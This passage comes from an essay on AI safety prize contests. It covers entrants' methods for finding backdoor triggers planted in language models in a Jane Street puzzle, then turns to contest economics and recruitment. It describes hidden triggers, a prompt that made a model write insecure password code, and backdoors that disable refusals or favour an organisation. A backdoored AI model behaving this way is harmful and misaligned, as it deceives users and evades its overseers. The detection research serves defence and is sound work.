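Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the warm-up model. With α at about 5, the model mostly recited the golden ratio, 1.618…, in English words, which revealed the hidden behaviour before entrants knew the trigger. This led entrants to try other mathematical constants, and they found that questions about π made the warm-up model itself (α = 1) recite the golden ratio too. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of π.

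fremko, in *Warmup task*, the public thread where entrants compared notes on this method, also described a careful check of a different one. The method looked for single words or symbols that the altered model processed unusually, and it found no obvious trigger in the warm-up model. To find out whether the method worked, fremko trained a new model with three known triggers. The search easily picked out two emoji but missed a phrase of four invented words, which the model read as 11 common fragments. The failure on the warm-up model therefore suggested a longer trigger. fremko published the new model and its training data, and set up a Discord chat group for other entrants. This was generous behaviour in a contest for $50,000, and it contrasts with the secrecy that Delaney expects from prizes.

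The trigger for the first large model was a board from the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. When the prompt was a grid of full stops and capital Os, the model counted each cell's neighbours and output the next board.

The astrophysicist found this on the last day, after spending most of a month trying to solve the puzzle without the weights. Comparing the first large model with the original showed that the altered parts responded especially strongly to "O" and ".O". Google's Gemini model suggested the Game of Life. In the astrophysicist's two published examples, the first large model calculated the next board correctly. Adding "Solve this:" before a grid stopped it from doing so, and another of the large models did not respond to the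 grid this way.

Kruger had used much the same method and seen many of the same symbols, but dismissed them as noise because words such as "October" looked more like a trigger.

### Convincing wrong answers

On 23 March, Kruger claimed to have solved all four models. The proposed triggers for the large models were "Current date: October 2025", "You are Edward Earth." and "You are The Dormant One." The main evidence was that each model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but agreed after its supposed trigger. Another participant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

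All of Kruger's answers were wrong. Kruger had worked on them for six weeks alongside a full-time job, recorded over 5,000 tests, rented clusters of powerful chips and set up a panel of five AI models to debate strategy. In a correction, Kruger explained that the models being tested had only been role-playing, as many chat models do. Kruger had checked that other months did not produce the "October" effect, but this did not rule out an ordinary quirk of the model.

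Kruger had also investigated the organisers, searching profiles, personal websites and a deleted software repository. The search turned up one organiser's favourite bands, an interest in sea slugs and a fascination with a well-known paper on backdoors. That paper used dates as triggers, which helped persuade Kruger that "October" was the answer. Alex had also reasoned about the puzzle's designer, with more success. Entrants in any puzzle contest can study the person who set it as well as the problem, which may take them further from the skill the funder wants to encourage. Choosing triggers at random from a long list would make such research less useful.

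Other entrants were more cautious. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first large model to write code for checking a password. The code normally compared a scrambled form of the password, which is safer, but it compared plain text when the instructions before the request read "Current year: 2025." Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the safer code, but the greeting "Hello." also produced the unsafe version. A second result, from a different large model, looked promising until the same prompt worked on the first model too. The author therefore didn't claim to have found any of the backdoors.

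*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by two friends, went further than most. The pair adapted a standard attack, which changes a prompt piece by piece to make a chosen output more likely, to run on the full-size models. It produced strings of apparent nonsense that made each model repeat a particular word. They checked that the attack worked less well when they swapped the words between models, and that it found no reliable triggers in the original model. These were good checks, but the word they found for the first model, "ODE", had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

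False leads are almost inevitable in a search this large. If an entrant tries 5,000 prompts and one harmless prompt in 500 produces a strange answer, the search will turn up about ten false leads. Repeating the prompts may not rule these out, since a model can give the same strange answer every time. Trying them on the original model should eliminate some. But training a backdoor into a model can accidentally change its other behaviour, so a real difference from the original may still be unrelated to the backdoor.

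Jane Street reported that the warm-up backdoor often responded to general mentions of π, although they had meant it to respond only to the digits. This slowed the astrophysicist down a lot, because so many prompts worked that none seemed to be the true trigger. Before opening a contest like this, organisers should test how widely each backdoor responds and decide which answers they will accept.

### Separating the problem from the purse

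The Jane Street contest is the main example of an enjoyable AI safety puzzle. It drew about 100 entrants, but several contests with very different purses attracted more.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* offered only $3,000. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small model to detect eight features of a text, such as whether it mentions food. The model represented seven of them in the same simple way, and entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the model represented it. BlueDot lists 153 correct submissions, more than the number of entrants in Jane Street's contest. It also asked entrants to train a model with an even stranger representation, which gave the judges a way to choose between correct submissions and gave solvers a reason to continue.

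| Contest | Purse | Participation | Participation per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Space Agency, 2025 | $1,000 | 217 teams | 217 |
| BlueDot Impact | $3,000 | 153 correct submissions | 51 |
| ARC, 2020 | $20,000 | 913 teams | 46 |
| Jane Street, 2026 | $50,000 | about 100 entrants | 2 |
| ARC Prize, 2025 | about $1 million | 1,455 teams | 1.5 |
| Konwinski Prize, first round | $1 million | 616 teams | 0.6 |

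The small contests attracted far more people per dollar, but the largest total, ARC's 1,455 teams, came from a contest with a million-dollar purse. ARC's puzzles are enjoyable too, so that turnout doesn't show how many people a large purse would attract to a dull problem. The counts are also hard to compare because a Kaggle team can upload a slightly altered copy of someone else's code in a few minutes, whereas Jane Street's entrants had to investigate enormous models. If they worked for 40 hours each on average, Jane Street got 4,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour.

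Jane Street also had advantages that another organiser could not easily copy. It had been setting puzzles for years. Jane Street's *Number Cross 2* (2015) lists a T-shirt as one month's prize. eFinancialCareers' *The Goldman Sachs analysts and game devs solving Jane Street's curious puzzle* reports that 90 people solved a later puzzle about fencing off a grid of hexagons, and that the firm publishes solvers' names. Jane Street's *Advent of FPGA Challenge 2025* reports over 200 submissions to a separate circuit design challenge. Many people who like difficult puzzles therefore already followed the firm, and some hoped to work there.

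Publicity is just as hard to separate from the appeal of the problem. Jane Street regularly advertises on Patel's podcast, which has many listeners interested in AI. In autumn 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) promoted another of the firm's contests, in which entrants design a computer chip and Jane Street pays to manufacture its favourites. This prize may fit the engagement argument better than cash, since a custom chip appeals mainly to people who enjoy designing one. The firm had prepared entrants with an easier puzzle about reading a chip's layout. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC* supplied a practice file for it and pointed to free software.

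Free tools can matter more than the puzzle or the prize money. One person in fremko's thread asked how to run the warm-up model, which needed more memory than the free version of Google Colab provided. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest to improve a small language model using at most ten minutes of training on eight chips. OpenAI supplied the data, a working model and the scoring software, and received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. Many participants used AI agents to write code, which made it easier to take part but harder for OpenAI to review the entries.

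No study of AI safety contests appears to have changed only the purse while keeping the problem, sponsor, publicity and tools the same. An organiser could run one without much difficulty by inviting 4,000 similar people and dividing them at random into four groups. Two groups would receive an enjoyable puzzle and two a duller task of similar difficulty. Within each pair, one group would compete for $5,000 and the other for $50,000. If 5% of the people offered the smaller purse entered and 7% of those offered the larger one did, the difference of 2 percentage points would be about 2.7 times its standard error and therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

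The same experiment would measure the effect of the puzzle and test whether money matters less when people enjoy the work. The organiser should also record how long entrants keep working, because a puzzle that attracts many people for an hour may produce less than a dull task that a few take seriously. The main practical problem is that entrants talk to each other, and those offered the smaller purse might give up if they hear about the larger one.

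### What a constructed puzzle teaches about real models

People who worked on the 2025 network learned to reverse-engineer a program that someone had disguised as a neural network. Alex could match its neurons to the variables in MD5 because the designer had put each one there for a purpose. Networks trained in the ordinary way have no such plan, and a single neuron may contribute to many unrelated tasks. Much of Alex's method would therefore not help an interpretability researcher, though his persistence would.

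In 2023, Stephen Casper, who later ran the SaTML competition described earlier, set two challenges that came closer to real conditions by using trained networks. He trained an image classifier and a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on data he had labelled according to secret rules. Solvers had to recover each rule and explain how the network carried it out. The reward for each was a donation of less than $1,000 to charity. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both challenges during a hackathon and recovered the image classifier's rule, which Casper confirmed. Interpretability researchers often cannot check an explanation of a trained network, so a known rule is valuable even when the network is tiny.

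The 2026 contest used full-size language models, and its results are more relevant to safety. About 100 people, some with rented clusters, could examine every weight and compare the altered models with the original, but they found only one of the three main backdoors. This suggests that independent researchers can't yet reliably find a hidden trigger in a large model, though a well-funded team with more time might succeed. Jane Street has not revealed the two remaining triggers, so people can keep working on them, but researchers can't learn why their methods failed.

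The successful methods also required the original model. Someone who downloads an altered version of a public model could realistically get the original too. But the methods would not help with a backdoor that a company introduced while training a new model, when there might be no clean version to compare. The astrophysicist ended by asking whether anyone could have solved the contest without the originals.

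Jane Street's entrants also knew that every model contained a backdoor. Someone checking models in practice would expect most of them to be clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a test that detected 90% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would, out of 100,000 models, correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A contest in which every model has a backdoor never penalises a method for flagging clean models.

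Organisers can correct this by including clean models, as the Trojan Detection Challenge did. In July 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 to anyone who could find the backdoor in one of seven models, five of which were decoys. The models had only 135 million parameters, so an ordinary computer could run them. The organisers promised to reveal the answer on a fixed date and show that it matched an earlier commitment, so they could not change it to avoid paying.

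A few puzzles can't represent the range of backdoors an attacker might use. Reciting the golden ratio is harmless and easy to recognise, which makes it a good prize target, but an attacker would probably want something less conspicuous. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* presents a benchmark of many models with different backdoors and discusses which kinds are worth defending against. Its examples include triggers that stop a model from refusing harmful requests or make it favour a particular organisation. A method that works across such a benchmark is more likely to be useful than one that solves a single puzzle.

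Some of the contest's wrong answers might also matter to a real user. The unsafe password code was not one of Jane Street's intended backdoors, so it earned no credit as a solution. But a company planning to use the model would want to know that a harmless statement about the year could make it write less secure code. An organiser could offer smaller awards for unintended faults like this if entrants showed that the faults were reproducible and absent from the original model.

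## Whether contests bring people into AI safety work

Jane Street's 2026 contest got about 100 people to study backdoors, at least for a while. A funder that wants to enlarge the field also needs to know how many produced something useful and how many were still working on AI safety a year later. Organisers usually report the number of entrants, which is easier to collect than the other two figures but less informative.

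### Entering, contributing and staying

Even a weekend contest can lose many participants before they submit anything. In December 2022 Apart Research, a group that organises short research events, ran a hackathon on testing AI systems. Of the 63 people who signed up, 34 submitted work, in 11 projects. The judges awarded $2,200 in prizes.

Some projects gave other researchers something to build on. One team made a small collection of language models with backdoors and offered 50 euros to the first person with a method for finding the trigger. Another proposed a benchmark for how well a model resists training on wrong answers. A reader pointed out that a model that always answered "42" would get the top score, because it couldn't learn anything. The team could probably have fixed this with more time, which is one reason it matters whether people continue after the weekend.

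Apart's exit survey found a rise of 10 percentage points "for working on AI safety". If this means that the average participant's stated chance of working in the field rose by that much, and all 34 participants answered, the field gained an expected 3.4 people, for about $650 in prize money each. But participants answered at the end of an event they rated 8 out of 10, and their interest may have faded afterward. If only a third of the increase lasted, the expected gain was about one person.

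Even a count of the entrants who stay in the field would not measure a contest's effect, because people who enter AI safety contests are already unusually interested in the subject. Suppose a $65,000 contest has 200 entrants, and 20 of them work in the field two years later, which looks like $3,250 per researcher. If 16 of the 20 would have joined anyway, the contest brought in four people, at $16,250 each. It may also have helped some of the 16 start sooner, and an organiser could count a year's head start as an extra year of research.

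When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. This is encouraging for field-building in general, but the question covered more than contests. The survey also left out people who had tried the field and given up, and respondents can't be sure what they would have done without the project they named.

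### The Center for AI Safety's estimate

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published models to estimate how much research its field-building programmes add per dollar. CAIS's *Work overview* includes competitions among these programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which entrants looked for backdoors in neural networks, along with a social event and a workshop at the NeurIPS conference.

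The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model multiplies

research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

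and adds up the result over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

The weights make a large difference. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Research on backdoors counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Research done a year from now counts for 20% less than the same research done today.

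For the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their research time on relevant backdoor work, with a weight of 10. The other half had a weight of 0.1, so the average was 5.05. CAIS then assumed that the contest moved 2% of research towards backdoors. Its new average of 5.15 matches a shift of 2% of the less relevant half, or 1% of all their research:

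0.51 × 10 + 0.49 × 0.1 ≈ 5.15

Engineers, who made up a much larger share of participants than at the other two events, did not change their research at all.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| NeurIPS social event | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Imagined prize on a more relevant topic | $50,000 | 490 | $100 |
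| One year of a talented scientist's work | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Five years of a talented doctoral student's work | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

On these figures, the contest produced research at less than half the cost of funding a scientist directly. But CAIS calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", and most came from brief thought by staff or outside practitioners. When a reader asked how it had estimated changes in participants' research plans, CAIS replied that it had asked people with experience of the programmes what they believed participants worked on before and after. It said it would prefer to survey the participants in future.

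The hypothetical prize for research on making AI systems averse to gaining power shows how much the estimated benefit can depend on a guess about a topic's relevance. CAIS assumes that this prize would offer $15,000 less than the Trojan Detection Challenge and that the same proportion of research would shift afterwards. It rates the topic as ten times as relevant, and the estimated benefit per dollar is about 25 times as high. CAIS acknowledges that the result could differ by a factor of more than 1,000 between two plausible views of which topics matter.

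The number of participants is also doubtful. CAIS's intermediate figures imply that about 200 people took part in the Trojan Detection Challenge. That is close to the 175 who registered for its main task, but only 18 teams competed in that task. If those teams averaged four people each and nobody else took part, the benefit falls to about 9 QARYs at $6,900 each, which is more than the cost of funding the scientist. The other tasks may have drawn more people, so the true number of participants could be anywhere between 72 and about 200.

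The comparison with salaries has another weakness. CAIS assumes that the funded scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and moves entirely from irrelevant work to backdoors, but that the benefit stops when the money does. It also assumes that contest entrants keep their small change of direction for many years. A year of full-time work on a subject seems at least as likely as a contest to have a lasting effect.

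The social event's figure is the hardest to believe. A reader calculated that the model assigns about half a QARY to each attendee, and CAIS counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. CAIS warned against dropping a programme just because the model ranked it lower.

### What became of the winners

Alexander Turner is the clearest example of a prizewinner who became an established safety researcher. He was studying molecule design when he entered the AI Alignment Prize. He then wrote his doctoral thesis at Oregon State University on how to keep AI systems from seeking power, and later worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

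Tom Everitt, who shared the top prize in the second round, also went to DeepMind. The contest can hardly have brought him into the field, because he was already writing a doctoral thesis on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and his winning paper came from that work. A count of prizewinners at leading AI companies would still credit the contest equally for Turner and Everitt.

Most of the prize's other leading winners were also already working on AI safety. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Vanessa Kosoy won for describing a research programme she had already begun and has continued since. The contest may have helped them finish or publish particular pieces, as Garrabrant and Kosoy said it did, but they would have been safety researchers without it.

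Turner's case isn't proof either. Someone willing to work on an essay for months for a small chance of $2,500 might well have changed fields without a prize. The prize may have made the change easier by giving him confidence or a reputation, but his later career would look the same whether or not it did.

The contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would support a better study, because ARC published a list of its awards. A researcher could look up everyone on the list and compare the people who narrowly won prizes with those who received only honourable mentions. A single counterexample sometimes separated the two groups. If the narrow winners stayed in alignment research much more often, the larger award probably helped. The comparison would not show how many people the contest attracted to AI safety work, since both groups had entered it.

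### Contests as recruitment

Some organisers use a contest to fill a job, and it is easy to check whether they hired an entrant. In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for essays of up to 1,000 words on difficult questions about AI, such as how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he said he was looking for a research collaborator. He expected an ordinary advertisement to bring in 1,000 résumés that would not show whether an applicant could make sense of many technical arguments. He encouraged people without expertise to enter, and chose questions that AI models had not answered to his satisfaction.

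Patel received more than 600 essays. Reading them all once at 250 words a minute would take about 40 hours, which is not much time to spend filling an important job. The entrants did most of the work. If each spent ten hours on an essay, they spent 6,000 hours in total, or three working years, competing for three prizes and perhaps one job.

Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University who specialises in biosecurity, won first prize. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, came second, and Michael Li, a master's student in public policy at Harvard, came third. Patel didn't mention a hire when he announced the winners. He had said from the start that winning would not guarantee an offer and that people who didn't want the job could enter, so he may have found his collaborator among the lower-placed entrants. But the top two winners, at least, were not unknown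 people looking for work.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and think tank on China and technology, may have had more success. In his reply to Delaney, Austin recalled that it ran an essay contest with the prediction-market company Manifold and hired the winner as an editor, but he added "I think". ChinaTalk's published terms offered $6,000 for essays making a bold prediction about China, including $3,500 and a podcast appearance for the winner and $100 for each of the first five credible entries. The terms did not mention a job, and the staff biographies on ChinaTalk's website don't say how anyone joined, so Austin's memory is the only source for the hire.

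In 2026 ChinaTalk launched a $50,000 contest on AI and China, saying that it aimed to find full-time staff and that entering was the best way to get a job there. This fits Austin's account, since an organisation that had hired well from a contest would have reason to hold another. The format also requires less work from unsuccessful entrants than Patel's did. People first send a paragraph on each of up to three ideas. ChinaTalk pays $250 for each idea it likes and gives feedback before entrants spend a few weeks on the full piece.

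Jane Street also treats its puzzles as recruitment. It wrote that anyone who could solve its hand-built neural network had a decent chance of fitting in at the firm, and it ended its account of Alex's solution by inviting readers to apply. It did not say whether Alex applied. Jane Street is a trading firm, so even if its puzzles recruit very well, AI safety gains little unless the people it hires work on safety there or later move into the field. A safety organisation that sponsors such a puzzle might want to invite applications for its own jobs.

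### Salaries or prizes

The case for salaries is that research takes sustained attention, and people can rarely work on a contest outside their evenings. ChinaTalk pays an entry-level researcher $100,000 a year, so at that rate a funder with $50,000 could pay for half a year of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. If a contest with the same purse attracts 100 people for 40 hours each, it gets 4,000 hours. But if everyone needs 30 hours to understand the problem, only 1,000 of those hours go to research. The employee would have 970 hours left after learning the same problem.

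The 100 participants have also learned about the problem. The 3,000 hours they spent learning are wasted if they all leave AI safety, but could be worth more than the entries if several stay. The comparison therefore depends on how many stay, which contests usually don't track.

Supporters of contests reply that salaries and fellowships can go only to people the funder has already found. Someone with no relevant degree may look unpromising on an application but write an excellent answer to a hard question. Patel ran his contest for this reason, and Austin thinks prizes are very good at revealing talent. Austin also says that winning or judging a prize can help people get visas, which might matter more than the cash to a researcher who wants to move to where the jobs are.

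A funder can also use a contest to choose whom to hire. If ChinaTalk fills one post through its $50,000 contest, the purse equals half the first year's salary. Ignoring the value of the winning pieces, the new researcher would have to be 50% more productive that year than someone hired through ordinary applications to justify the expense. If the researcher stays for three years, the required gain falls to 17%, and hiring two people would halve both figures. Contests therefore make more sense for organisations that have several posts to fill and find it hard to judge applicants.

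Contests also miss people with little free time. A parent with a full-time job may be a better researcher than a student with a free winter, but can't spend weeks on a puzzle that will probably pay nothing. ChinaTalk's $250 payments help a little. A short paid trial for promising applicants would reach more of these people, though the funder would again have to decide whom to invite.

CAIS also modelled programmes for students, with inconclusive results. It estimated that undergraduate research stipends cost about $2,900 per QARY, close to its estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge. For the Atlas Fellowship, which supported high-school students, the estimate was more than $200,000 per QARY. However, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that CAIS had not discussed its assumptions with the fellowship's key organisers. The 20% annual discount also greatly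 reduces the estimated value of any programme for teenagers, who may not finish a doctorate for eight years or more.

### What an organiser would need to record

An organiser should start collecting data when people register. A short form could ask about their current job, how many hours a week they already spend on AI safety and what they expect to be doing in a year. Everyone who signs up should get the form, since people who never submit an entry may still have learned enough to change their plans, or been put off the subject. It should also ask for a long-term email address and permission to look up their later work.

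The organiser could repeat the questions after one and two years, and check the answers against published papers, code and job histories. Replies alone could be misleading, because people who have left the field have less reason to answer. If 60 of 200 entrants reply and 30 of them work in AI safety, the rate is 50% among those who replied, but could be from 15% to 85% among all entrants.

Finding out what would have happened without the contest is harder. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. People who chose not to enter make a poor control group because they were probably less interested to begin with. If a hackathon has more qualified applicants than places, organisers could admit people by lottery and follow both those admitted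 and those turned away. Organisers of an open contest could instead hold a lottery for something scarce, such as mentoring or computing credits, though this would measure only the effect of the extra help.

A study of whether hackathons bring people into AI safety would have to be large. If 5% of people would have gone into the field anyway and a hackathon raised that to 10%, an organiser would need about 435 participants and as many non-participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 5% to 7%, each group would need about 2,200 people. Thirty-four people submitted work to Apart's hackathon, so organisers would have to ask the same questions at many events and pool the answers.
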